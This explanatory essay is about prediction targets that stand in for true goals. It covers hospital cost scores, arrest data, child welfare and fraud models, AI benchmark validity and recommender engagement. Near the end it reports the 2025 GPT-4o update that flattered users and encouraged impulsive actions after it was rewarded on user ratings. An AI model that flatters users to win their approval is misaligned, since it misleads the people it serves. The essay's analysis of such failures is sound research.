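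Predicting cost was an understandable choice, since hospitals run these programmes partly to save money. But the programmes save money by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget might have done better to predict avoidable costs.

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the target to one that combined health with cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a drop of 84%, which is good evidence that the target was the problem. But this was a trial on the company's own data, and changes to the product were planned for later.

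Later work has mostly produced ways to catch such targets. In 2020 Congress asked a federal agency to review health algorithms based on race and ethnicity, according to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*. The cost score did not use race, so a review limited to algorithms that take race as an input would have missed it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* addresses the problem more directly by having developers check whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a statistical measure that can identify the least biased of the three targets above using a sample of 1,024 patients, but it can compare only targets that somebody has already recorded.

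Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) developed a method that corrects a model's predictions for errors in its target, provided the developer knows how common those errors are. A hospital would usually have to measure need directly in some patients to learn the error rate. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend taking such measurements even when the sample is too small to train a model, because it can still show which inputs to leave out.

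### Arrest as a stand-in for offending

Re-arrest, the target of COMPAS and similar court scores, depends on the police as well as the defendant. Ample evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences, where officers have a lot of discretion. Researchers who validate these scores have therefore often used arrests for violent crime, which they regard as a less biased measure.

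*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested that assumption on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The records describe the offender whether or not the police made an arrest, so the researchers could calculate how often an offence led to one. They kept only incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White.

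| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For assault and robbery, the gap is the reverse of the one critics of risk scores usually worry about. Much of it comes from geography. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, the figures were 54% and 57%. Within each city, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. A score trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk from people in Memphis, because police there arrest a smaller share of those who commit assault. It would also tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders, since only about a quarter of reported rapes led to an arrest.

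Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police cooperate less. Their data cannot confirm either explanation, and some of the variation may come from differences in how police forces record incidents. The data also leave out unreported crimes, and in 2019 people reported only about two in five violent victimisations to the police. If about half of reported assaults lead to an arrest, perhaps one in five of all assaults does, although reporting rates differ between crimes. The study also could not count wrongful arrests.

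A single adjustment for race can't correct for all this, because it would have to go in opposite directions for drug offences and robbery, and it would differ from city to city. The inputs have the same fault as the target, since a defendant's criminal history is largely a list of arrests. A score can therefore do well on held-out data partly by identifying people the police tend to catch.

### Foster placement and errors in benefit claims

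In the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, foster placement stands in for child maltreatment. Placement misses unreported maltreatment and cases where the child welfare agency helped the family and the child stayed at home. It also reflects the agency's own habits and mistakes. If caseworkers were too quick to remove children from certain families, a model that predicts placement accurately would give those families high scores. The score can also help bring about the placement it predicts, since the agency can't place a child from a family it never investigates.

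The main evidence in the tool's favour is the link between its scores and hospital treatment for injuries. But Coston notes that reporters who investigated child welfare algorithms in 2022 and 2023 questioned whether they simply flag families who have more contact with social services. Children with high scores may be in more danger on average, and a family that relies on public services may still get a higher score than an equally dangerous family that pays for private help. The hospital comparison can't rule this out, because it shows only that the score contains some information about harm. A better check would compare injury rates among families with the same score but different histories of using public services, much as Obermeyer and colleagues compared illness among patients with the same score.

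The British Department for Work and Pensions wanted to find fraudulent benefit claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department chose as its target whether a claim contained an inaccuracy. As Coston points out, this includes honest mistakes as well as fraud. It also leaves out any fraud that officials never detected. People with complicated circumstances have more to report and therefore more chances to make a mistake, so a model might rate them as more likely to be dishonest.

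Independent investigations reported in the press in 2024 found that the algorithm made systematically more errors for some groups, with differences by age, disability and other characteristics. This doesn't prove that the target was the cause, because unrepresentative data could produce the same pattern. To separate the two, someone would have to establish which inaccurate claims in a sample were deliberate. The target would also be a good one if the department wanted only to correct wrong payments and wrote to claimants without accusing them of anything, because it would then need to find honest mistakes.

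### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. A model trained on too few Black patients will probably predict their costs badly, and comparing its accuracy by race will reveal the problem. In the hospital case, however, the cost score passed that comparison because the bias was in the costs themselves.

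The immediate cause was the choice of target. Mullainathan (2021) explains that choice by noting that people in health care often use "utilization" and "health" as synonyms. The way the industry judged its products made the habit harder to break. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how well they predicted cost. A company that had switched to predicting illness would probably have looked worse in that comparison. In the researchers' experiment, the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of costs when the algorithm predicted cost and 12.1% when it predicted illness.

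In all of these cases, the problem enters the record only after somebody acts. A patient reaches a doctor, a police officer makes an arrest, an agency removes a child, or an official notices a mistake. A model trained on the record learns to predict those actions along with the illness, crime, harm or fraud behind them.

### When target and goal nearly coincide

Loan default is a much better target for a lender that wants to avoid losses. When a borrower stops paying, the lender loses money, and its own accounts already show the missed payments.

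Defaults still don't measure the lender's losses exactly. A borrower who stops paying after one month of a $10,000 loan costs the lender nearly the whole amount, while one who stops in the last month costs it a few hundred dollars, yet each counts as one default. The lender can fix this by predicting dollars lost, which its accounts also contain, whereas a hospital has no comparable record of its patients' needs. A more serious limit, which falls under premise 2, is that the lender sees defaults only among people it lent to, just as an employer has ratings only for the people it hired. The lender could reduce this problem by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

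Whether default is the right thing to predict depends on whose goal is at issue. Guerdan and colleagues list it as a proxy for the broader idea of creditworthiness. Someone may repay a loan only by skipping meals, which is a success for the lender but a poor outcome for the borrower. Credit scores also reflect inequalities in employment and pay. If low pay makes people in one group more likely to default, a score that reflects this measures the lender's losses correctly, and any objection to using it belongs under premise 5.

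A law can also make the prediction target match the goal of the decision. Under New York State law, judges deciding on pretrial release must focus on the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court, and courts record who fails to appear. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, point out that a prediction suited to this decision may suit sentencing much less well, because a sentencing judge also considers the defendant's culpability and remorse, and society's sense of what the crime deserves. They call the error of ignoring such considerations "omitted payoff bias." A developer therefore has to check the target again each time an institution uses the same score for a new decision.

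### The comparison with human judgment

An institution that abandons a flawed score must decide some other way, and unaided human judgment can be very poor. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in New Jersey predicted whether 960 defendants would reoffend. Their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.2 with what happened over the next 20 years. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A mediocre score could improve on this, and it would at least treat identical cases alike.

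It is hard to compare people and models fairly. Guerdan and colleagues observe that researchers usually score both on the same recorded target, although the people are often trying to judge something broader. In the hospital data, the model's advantage depended heavily on the target. Doctors and administrators enrolled 1.3% of patients in the programme, and those patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs. If the hospital had instead enrolled the same number of patients with the highest predicted costs, they would have accounted for 10.0%, more than three times as much. The model's advantage was much smaller on active chronic conditions, where the figures were 4.7% for the model and 3.3% for the people.

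Still, the cost model did better than the doctors even on a measure of illness. This is evidence in favour of imperfect targets, but it isn't decisive. The doctors had already seen the commercial score, so they were not judging independently of it. Eligibility rules also limited whom they could enrol, and they may have known which patients would benefit. The cost model didn't do better in every respect, since 17.2% of the patients it chose were Black, compared with 19.2% of those actually enrolled.

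Pretrial release offers a cleaner test. Researchers cannot know what detained defendants would have done if released, but some judges are more lenient than others, and courts sometimes assign cases almost at random. Researchers can therefore take the defendants whom lenient judges released and have the algorithm pick the riskiest to detain until the detention rate matches that of stricter judges. They then compare crime among the defendants it would still release with crime among those the stricter judges released. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that algorithms predict risk much more accurately than judges in this kind of test.

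Mullainathan and Ludwig also describe a model trained only on failure to appear that did better than judges on re-arrest, violent crime and racial disparities. This partly answers the worry that a model predicts its own target well at the expense of other outcomes. The results on crime still depend on arrest data, with the faults that Fogliato and colleagues found, but the result on court appearances does not. Mullainathan and Ludwig helped to build an algorithm for New York City, so they are not disinterested. They acknowledge that many tools in use are no more accurate than people, and that a review of 19 tools for correctional facilities found their predictive validity "moderate at best". They blame poor construction, and argue that an algorithm is easier to fix than a person's judgment.

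In the hospital case, changing what the score predicted would have raised the Black share of enrolled patients more than doctors' overrides did. Doctors who could override the score enrolled a group that was 19.2% Black, while a random choice among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the Black share to 29.2%, and those patients would have accounted for 7.6% of all chronic conditions. The hospital could have used the same records to predict illness, which weakens the defence that predicting cost was better than leaving the choice to doctors.

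## What benchmark scores measure

AI developers face a version of the hospital's problem when they judge their own models. Nobody can observe a language model's reasoning ability directly, so researchers give many models the same questions, mark the answers by a fixed rule, and compare the results. The questions and the marking rule make up a benchmark, and the benchmark result is a proxy for the ability, which is the goal.

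*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides benchmarking into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve primary-school word problems, and the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the answer key. A developer whose model gets 95% might then claim that the model reasons well about mathematics.

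A benchmark score supports a claim about a model's ability only if every step in the inference from score to ability holds. A model may give correct answers because it saw the problems in training, and it may give wrong ones because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, although models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, which suggests that some had seen the originals. They consider it weaker evidence for the broader claim that a model is good at logical reasoning in general.

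### From narrow tasks to general abilities

Early benchmarks mostly supported narrow claims. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces modern benchmarks to the 1980s, when researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began to compete on shared data, with a referee to mark their results. Speech recognition benchmarks tested the task users wanted computers to do, which was to transcribe speech, so researchers only had to check that the test resembled real use.

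Later benchmarks were meant to cover more. One of ImageNet's creators called it, a collection of labelled photographs, an attempt to "map the entire world of objects". GLUE's creators presented a set of English language tasks as a test of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues compare such projects to a museum in a children's book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They don't deny that benchmarks are useful, but they argue that no finite data set can represent an ability as open-ended as understanding language.

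A finite set of tasks can be representative, just as a poll of 1,000 voters can represent a country if the pollsters draw names at random from the full register. The more damaging part of the objection is that benchmark developers had no comparable list of tasks to sample from. They had no theory of what understanding consists of, and they collected whatever tasks were easy to get.

### How developers defend their benchmarks

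Bean and colleagues found that benchmark developers still take questions from readily available data. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 specialists reviewed the 445 that introduced a benchmark for large language models. In 12.3% of these, the developers took all their questions from readily available data, and in another 27.0% they took some. Only 17.1% included any questions drawn at random from a defined set.

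The source of a benchmark's questions can matter even when each question is a good one. Some developers test language models on questions from AIME, a mathematics competition. AIME bans calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score may therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

Of the papers, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity. The reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as the use of problems from real programming work. Some papers compared the benchmark with others for similar phenomena (35.2%) or with a more realistic setting (31.2%). Most papers defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" are.

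Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a lead of two or three points over another model may be due to which questions happened to be on the test.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, keep unrelated skills such as formatting from affecting the result, choose questions that represent the whole task, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They also recommend checking whether models have already seen the questions, reporting uncertainty, studying the models' errors, and explaining why the results support the developers' claims. Studying errors can reveal problems that the other steps missed. For example, if models fail a reasoning benchmark mostly because they misread the questions,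 a higher score would mainly show that they had become better at reading.

These figures cover conference papers up to 2024 and leave out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most papers had one main reviewer, and agreement was only moderate on the 46 that two people reviewed. A benchmark may also be valid even if its developers never defended its validity, and checking this requires looking at how models perform.

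### Benchmarks that share a concept

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapts Campbell and Fiske's tests of convergent and discriminant validity to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Hardly any benchmark has been validated this way, so the study had no trusted standard for comparison and compared whole groups of benchmarks instead. It assigned each benchmark one of 11 concepts, based on how the benchmark's creators described it. Four were capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven concerned safety, such as bias, privacy and refusal of harmful requests.

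For every benchmark they ranked the models from best to worst, and for every pair of benchmarks they computed Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. With n models and no ties, it is

1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. If two benchmarks rank four models identically except that the top two change places, D is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. Desai and colleagues then averaged the correlations over pairs of benchmarks that share a concept, which they call convergence, and compared this with the average over pairs that do not, to assess discrimination.

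The researchers first dropped four benchmarks on which the better models were nearly tied and four on which the ranking depended on answer format. On one of these, they had told models to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions required a two-step route, such as "west north", so any model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong. Of the 53 models, 47 failed all 52.

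Among the remaining 48 benchmarks, those for the same safety concept often ranked models differently. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than that of benchmarks for the same capability concept. For bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that ranked high on one bias benchmark might rank anywhere on another.

The researchers also analyzed individual answers with a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty b, the predicted probability of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))), the same curve that reward models use for comparisons. They fitted the formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and tested both versions on a held-out fifth of the answers. If two benchmarks measure different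 things, separate abilities should predict those answers better.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Reasoning with knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| Refusal with over-refusal | 0.062 |

All the gains are small, probably because both versions also include the difficulty of each question, which predicts many of the answers by itself. But the order matches the rankings. Researchers designed benchmarks for over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on a refusal benchmark. The two kinds of benchmark measure different things, since models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42.

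Weak agreement doesn't prove that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs that need not rise and fall together. Bias may likewise have several parts, each with a sound benchmark of its own. If so, a developer cannot report the score on one bias benchmark as a substitute for scores on the others.

Some low scores also don't show whether a model lacks knowledge or declines to share it, which a developer would want to know. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

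### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, describes people in everyday situations and asks about them. In one example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons carelessly.

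Desai and colleagues took BBQ's average correlation with reasoning benchmarks, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with other bias benchmarks. The difference was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. When they ran the same test on OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, its existing label fit better than every capability by at least 0.52, so the method doesn't relabel every benchmark.

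BBQ accuracy was the only benchmark measure of bias that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and that Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026. A developer could raise this accuracy by improving a model's reasoning, without changing how the model treats people in open conversation.

In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, models predict from a person's race, gender, age and education whether that person earns more than $50,000. Models score worse the more their predictions differ between groups, so a model that captures real pay inequalities more accurately may look less fair. Models that rank high on knowledge benchmarks tend to rank low on this one, and that relationship is stronger than the one between its rankings and those of other bias benchmarks. Whether this is a fault depends on whether fairness means equal predictions or accurate ones.

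The design of a benchmark also affects its rankings. BBQ's results for gender agreed with its results for race far more than with another benchmark's results for gender. Across the bias benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.72 higher between results for different groups on the same benchmark than between results for the same group on different benchmarks. Similarly, the schoolchildren's ratings of a classmate's courtesy and honesty agreed with each other but not with a separate test of courtesy.

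Desai and colleagues suggest that marking by an AI judge has a similar effect, because whether two benchmarks shared a judge predicted their agreement better than whether they measured the same concept. They compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used an AI judge, and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks did, so the data can hardly separate the effect of the judge from the difference between refusal and the other two concepts.

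### One general ability or several

Capability benchmarks correlated well with one another. Excluding summarisation, which was distinct from the other concepts, the average correlation was the same to two decimal places whether or not two benchmarks shared a capability concept. The labels "reasoning" and "knowledge" therefore did not help predict which benchmarks would rank models alike.

If models differ in a general ability that helps with everything, we should expect strong correlations between benchmarks of different concepts. Suppose each benchmark score depends on general ability with weight a and on an independent, concept-specific ability with weight s, with all variables standardized. Two benchmarks of different concepts then correlate at a², and two of the same concept at a² + s². If a is 0.8 and s is 0.3, the correlations are 0.64 and 0.73. General ability thus explains why reasoning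 and knowledge scores correlate, but if each concept also involves its own ability, benchmarks of the same concept should correlate more strongly, by s².

The choice of models may have hidden that gap. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so differences in general ability may have outweighed differences in specific skills. Similarly, in a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, results in reading and arithmetic both rise with age, and a child's talent for one of them barely affects the ranking. The prompts may have blurred the concepts further, because most of the reasoning benchmarks asked for an answer without any working. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove general ability before comparing concepts.

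BBQ scores may also reflect general ability rather than reasoning in particular. Bias benchmarks barely correlate with one another, so any that depends on general ability will correlate better with capability benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This would make BBQ no more useful to someone who wants to know about bias.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate ability from model size, using results from 4,395 models on 19 tasks, including spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each result that model size predicted, so size explains some of the correlation, but far from all.

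Kearns then fitted a latent-factor model, which psychologists use to infer unobserved traits from test results. In its basic form,

B = LF + E.

B is the table of results, F holds each model's level on a few unobserved factors, L holds how much each task depends on each factor, and E is error. With five factors, the largest accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and models' levels on it rose with their size. Kearns's own version makes the factors depend partly on size and lets results rise along an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors then accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%, and corresponded roughly to simple lookup, sensitivity to meaning, and reasoning over many steps.

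He concludes that the single large factor was mostly a stand-in for size. But when he used the S-shaped curve without adjusting for size, he got nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, rather than the adjustment, therefore seems to have broken up the large factor.

A validity claim should also yield accurate predictions. Kearns left out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and predicted the results of the highest-scoring fifth of models on the missing task. His average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The improvement on the existing method was not statistically significant, and a single task accounts for about 70% of it. Still, both methods had much lower average errors than the prediction from size alone, which suggests that benchmark results help predict performance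 on tasks outside the benchmark, at least when the format is similar.

There is some sign that a model can lead another top model in one skill and trail it in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a higher overall rating than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an index by the research group Epoch AI, 166 to 164. Astra also set a record in mathematics, but it trails in software engineering, 164 to 167. If scores depended only on general ability, the same model should lead in both fields. One pair of models is weak evidence, but Desai and colleagues tested neither of them, and their finding may not hold for models so close in general ability.

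### Mathematics scores and open problems

The best support for benchmarks comes from mathematics, where progress on a test preceded progress on unsolved problems. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard problems whose answers a computer can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, solved 38% of Tier 4 problems at least once in ten attempts. The more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the open problems in a separate collection.

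By July, AI systems had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the unit distance problem, which is to find how often the same distance can occur among a given number of points in a plane. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4 and said the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

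The success of high-scoring FrontierMath models on open problems shows predictive validity in Jacobs and Wallach's sense, because solving an open problem is a different task from answering more benchmark questions. Memorised answers can't explain this success, since an unsolved problem has no published solution. Whatever faults FrontierMath had, models that scored high on it could do at least some real mathematics.

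The timing is weaker evidence that this particular benchmark was a good guide. Models improved at many things in 2026, so almost any benchmark that rose that year would have risen before or alongside the proofs. We also can't tell from announced successes how many attempts failed. Adamczewski and Bloom addressed this in *FrontierMath Erdős* by giving five AI systems the same budget and the same 68 conjectures, all from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and still open in August 2026. A system had to prove or disprove each one for no more than $300 in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none.

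Astra therefore scored 98% on Tier 4 but 3% on these conjectures. Bloom had picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, so 3% is not its success rate on open problems in general. Even so, nobody could have worked out either score from the other. The Tier 4 result is good evidence that Astra can do research-level mathematics, but a poor guide to how much.

*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that in June Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's 48 problems and removed another 7, together more than a third. Results from before and after June are therefore not strictly comparable. GPT-5.4 scored 38% before the repair, or about 18 problems. If none of those 18 was faulty, and the model could also have solved all 12 corrected problems, the repair alone would have raised its score to 30 of the remaining 41, or about 73%. In that extreme case, faulty problems would account for more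 than half of the rise from 38% to 98%.

### Code that passes its tests

In software, a study of working programmers' judgments shows a larger gap between benchmark and use. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from real open-source projects. A model writes a patch (a change to the code), and an automated grader runs tests on it. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) calls passing these tests a necessary first step, because tests capture only the behaviour they cover.

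METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of these projects whether they would accept AI-written patches. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the automated tests, along with 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 0.68. A model whose patches maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

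After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. Some had poor style or didn't follow the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem. In Messick's terms, the tests leave out part of what makes a patch good.

Other studies report lower failure rates than METR. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were incorrect, and another in which 12.75% of a system's patches were incorrect but passed. These studies counted only incorrect code, whereas METR's maintainers could also reject code that worked. Passing the tests is therefore better evidence that a patch works than that a project would accept it.

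OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to check one specific change, so the tests may also reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI has also warned that models may have seen SWE-bench Verified in training, as *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) recounts, and recommended a newer benchmark instead.

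METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had a single attempt, while a human programmer would usually get comments and revise. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, and later models may have narrowed the gap. On the other hand, METR told maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a patch include tests, which favoured the AI patches.

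The gap helps to explain why METR found in early 2025 that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models at the time could resolve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. A manager who read those figures as the share of a programmer's work that AI could take over would have been badly wrong.

Comparisons between models are safer, since both test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates rose from older models to newer ones. They can still mislead when models have similar scores. Of the 95 issues in METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

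## Predicting what people choose and what they want

A developer whose goal is to give people what they want has to choose which sense of "want" a model should predict. People can say what they want, just as programmers can say whether they would accept a patch, but a person can want something in several senses. A model that predicts one sense well may predict another badly.

Suppose a woman opens a video app at 11 p.m. and watches for two hours. If the app asked her after each clip, she would say she liked most of them. The next morning, she wishes she had stopped after twenty minutes. She would have been better off with more sleep, whatever she thinks about the evening.

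| Target | In the example | Usual record |
|---|---|---|
| Choice in the moment | She watches the next clip | Clicks and viewing time |
| Approval when asked | She says she liked it | Ratings and surveys |
| Endorsement on reflection | She regrets the evening | Later questions, which platforms seldom ask |
| Benefit | She loses sleep | Health and other outcomes, which the app doesn't record |

Choices are the easiest of the four to record, so developers most often train models on them. Benefit is the hardest to record, and it can conflict with endorsement. A patient may refuse a blood transfusion for religious reasons, after years of thought, and die sooner because of it. A hospital can't decide by collecting more data whether to predict what she would endorse or what would keep her alive.

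### Why longer sessions can leave users worse off

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a user sees, mostly predict what the user will choose in the moment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the developer to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could refill it without worrying.

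The model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item is tempting, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, knowing that it may lose control later.

Let v be the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W the value of whatever else the user could do with the time. After each item, she still wants more with probability q. With probability p, the item tempts her impulsive self to continue. She then spends an average of 1/(1 − q) items enjoying herself, and each gives her a net benefit of v − W. Once she has had enough, temptation keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs her W. So

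expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The table works this out for v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| More interesting | about 0.93 | 0 | 14 items | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 items | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.90 | about 0.83 | 15 items | 0 |

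A platform that observes only session length can't tell the more interesting content from the more tempting content, because both lengthen sessions from 10 items to 14. If the platform makes the content any more tempting than in the last row, the user expects to be worse off for opening the app and stops using it. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse.

Temptation isn't always bad in the model, because more tempting items may also be better. Suppose v rises steadily from 1.5 to 1.9 as p goes from 0 to 1. The net benefit then rises from 5 to 6 as p increases to 0.5, and falls to zero when p is about 0.9, where sessions are longest. Engagement is therefore a good target over only part of this range.

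The platform in this model aims only to maximize its users' welfare, so the problem would remain even if platforms stopped pursuing advertising revenue. The model shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. Someone who sees nothing wrong with wasting an evening could reject that assumption, and therefore also the claim that the longer session made the user worse off.

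### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter users chose with what they approved of. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users to install a browser extension, which collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

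Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they said how its author seemed to feel, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the most recent ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
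| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

An effect of 0.06 is tiny. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random recent tweet about 52% of the time, or about 45% of the time for political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased engagement by making people spend more time on the site, but approval barely rose overall and fell for political tweets.

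Milli and colleagues also tried approval as a target. They kept the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty that participant had rated. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. The selection contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

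A survey answer is more deliberate than a click, but the person still might not endorse it after thinking about it. Some participants may believe, on reflection, that they ought to hear from their opponents, and others may be content not to. The survey can't distinguish the two groups. It also can't show whether anyone benefited. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that lasted up to three months and found no significant effect of the ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps. Those experiments could not capture a slower effect, in which writers learn to produce whatever the algorithm favours.

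The re-ranking was an exploratory analysis of a small pool of tweets, about half of which the algorithm had already picked for engagement. A platform with millions of tweets might find polite ones from the other side that users would welcome. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### A chatbot update that users liked

Chatbot developers collect approval more directly, by letting users give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

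The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI described no experiment that removed only the ratings, so it is uncertain how much they contributed.

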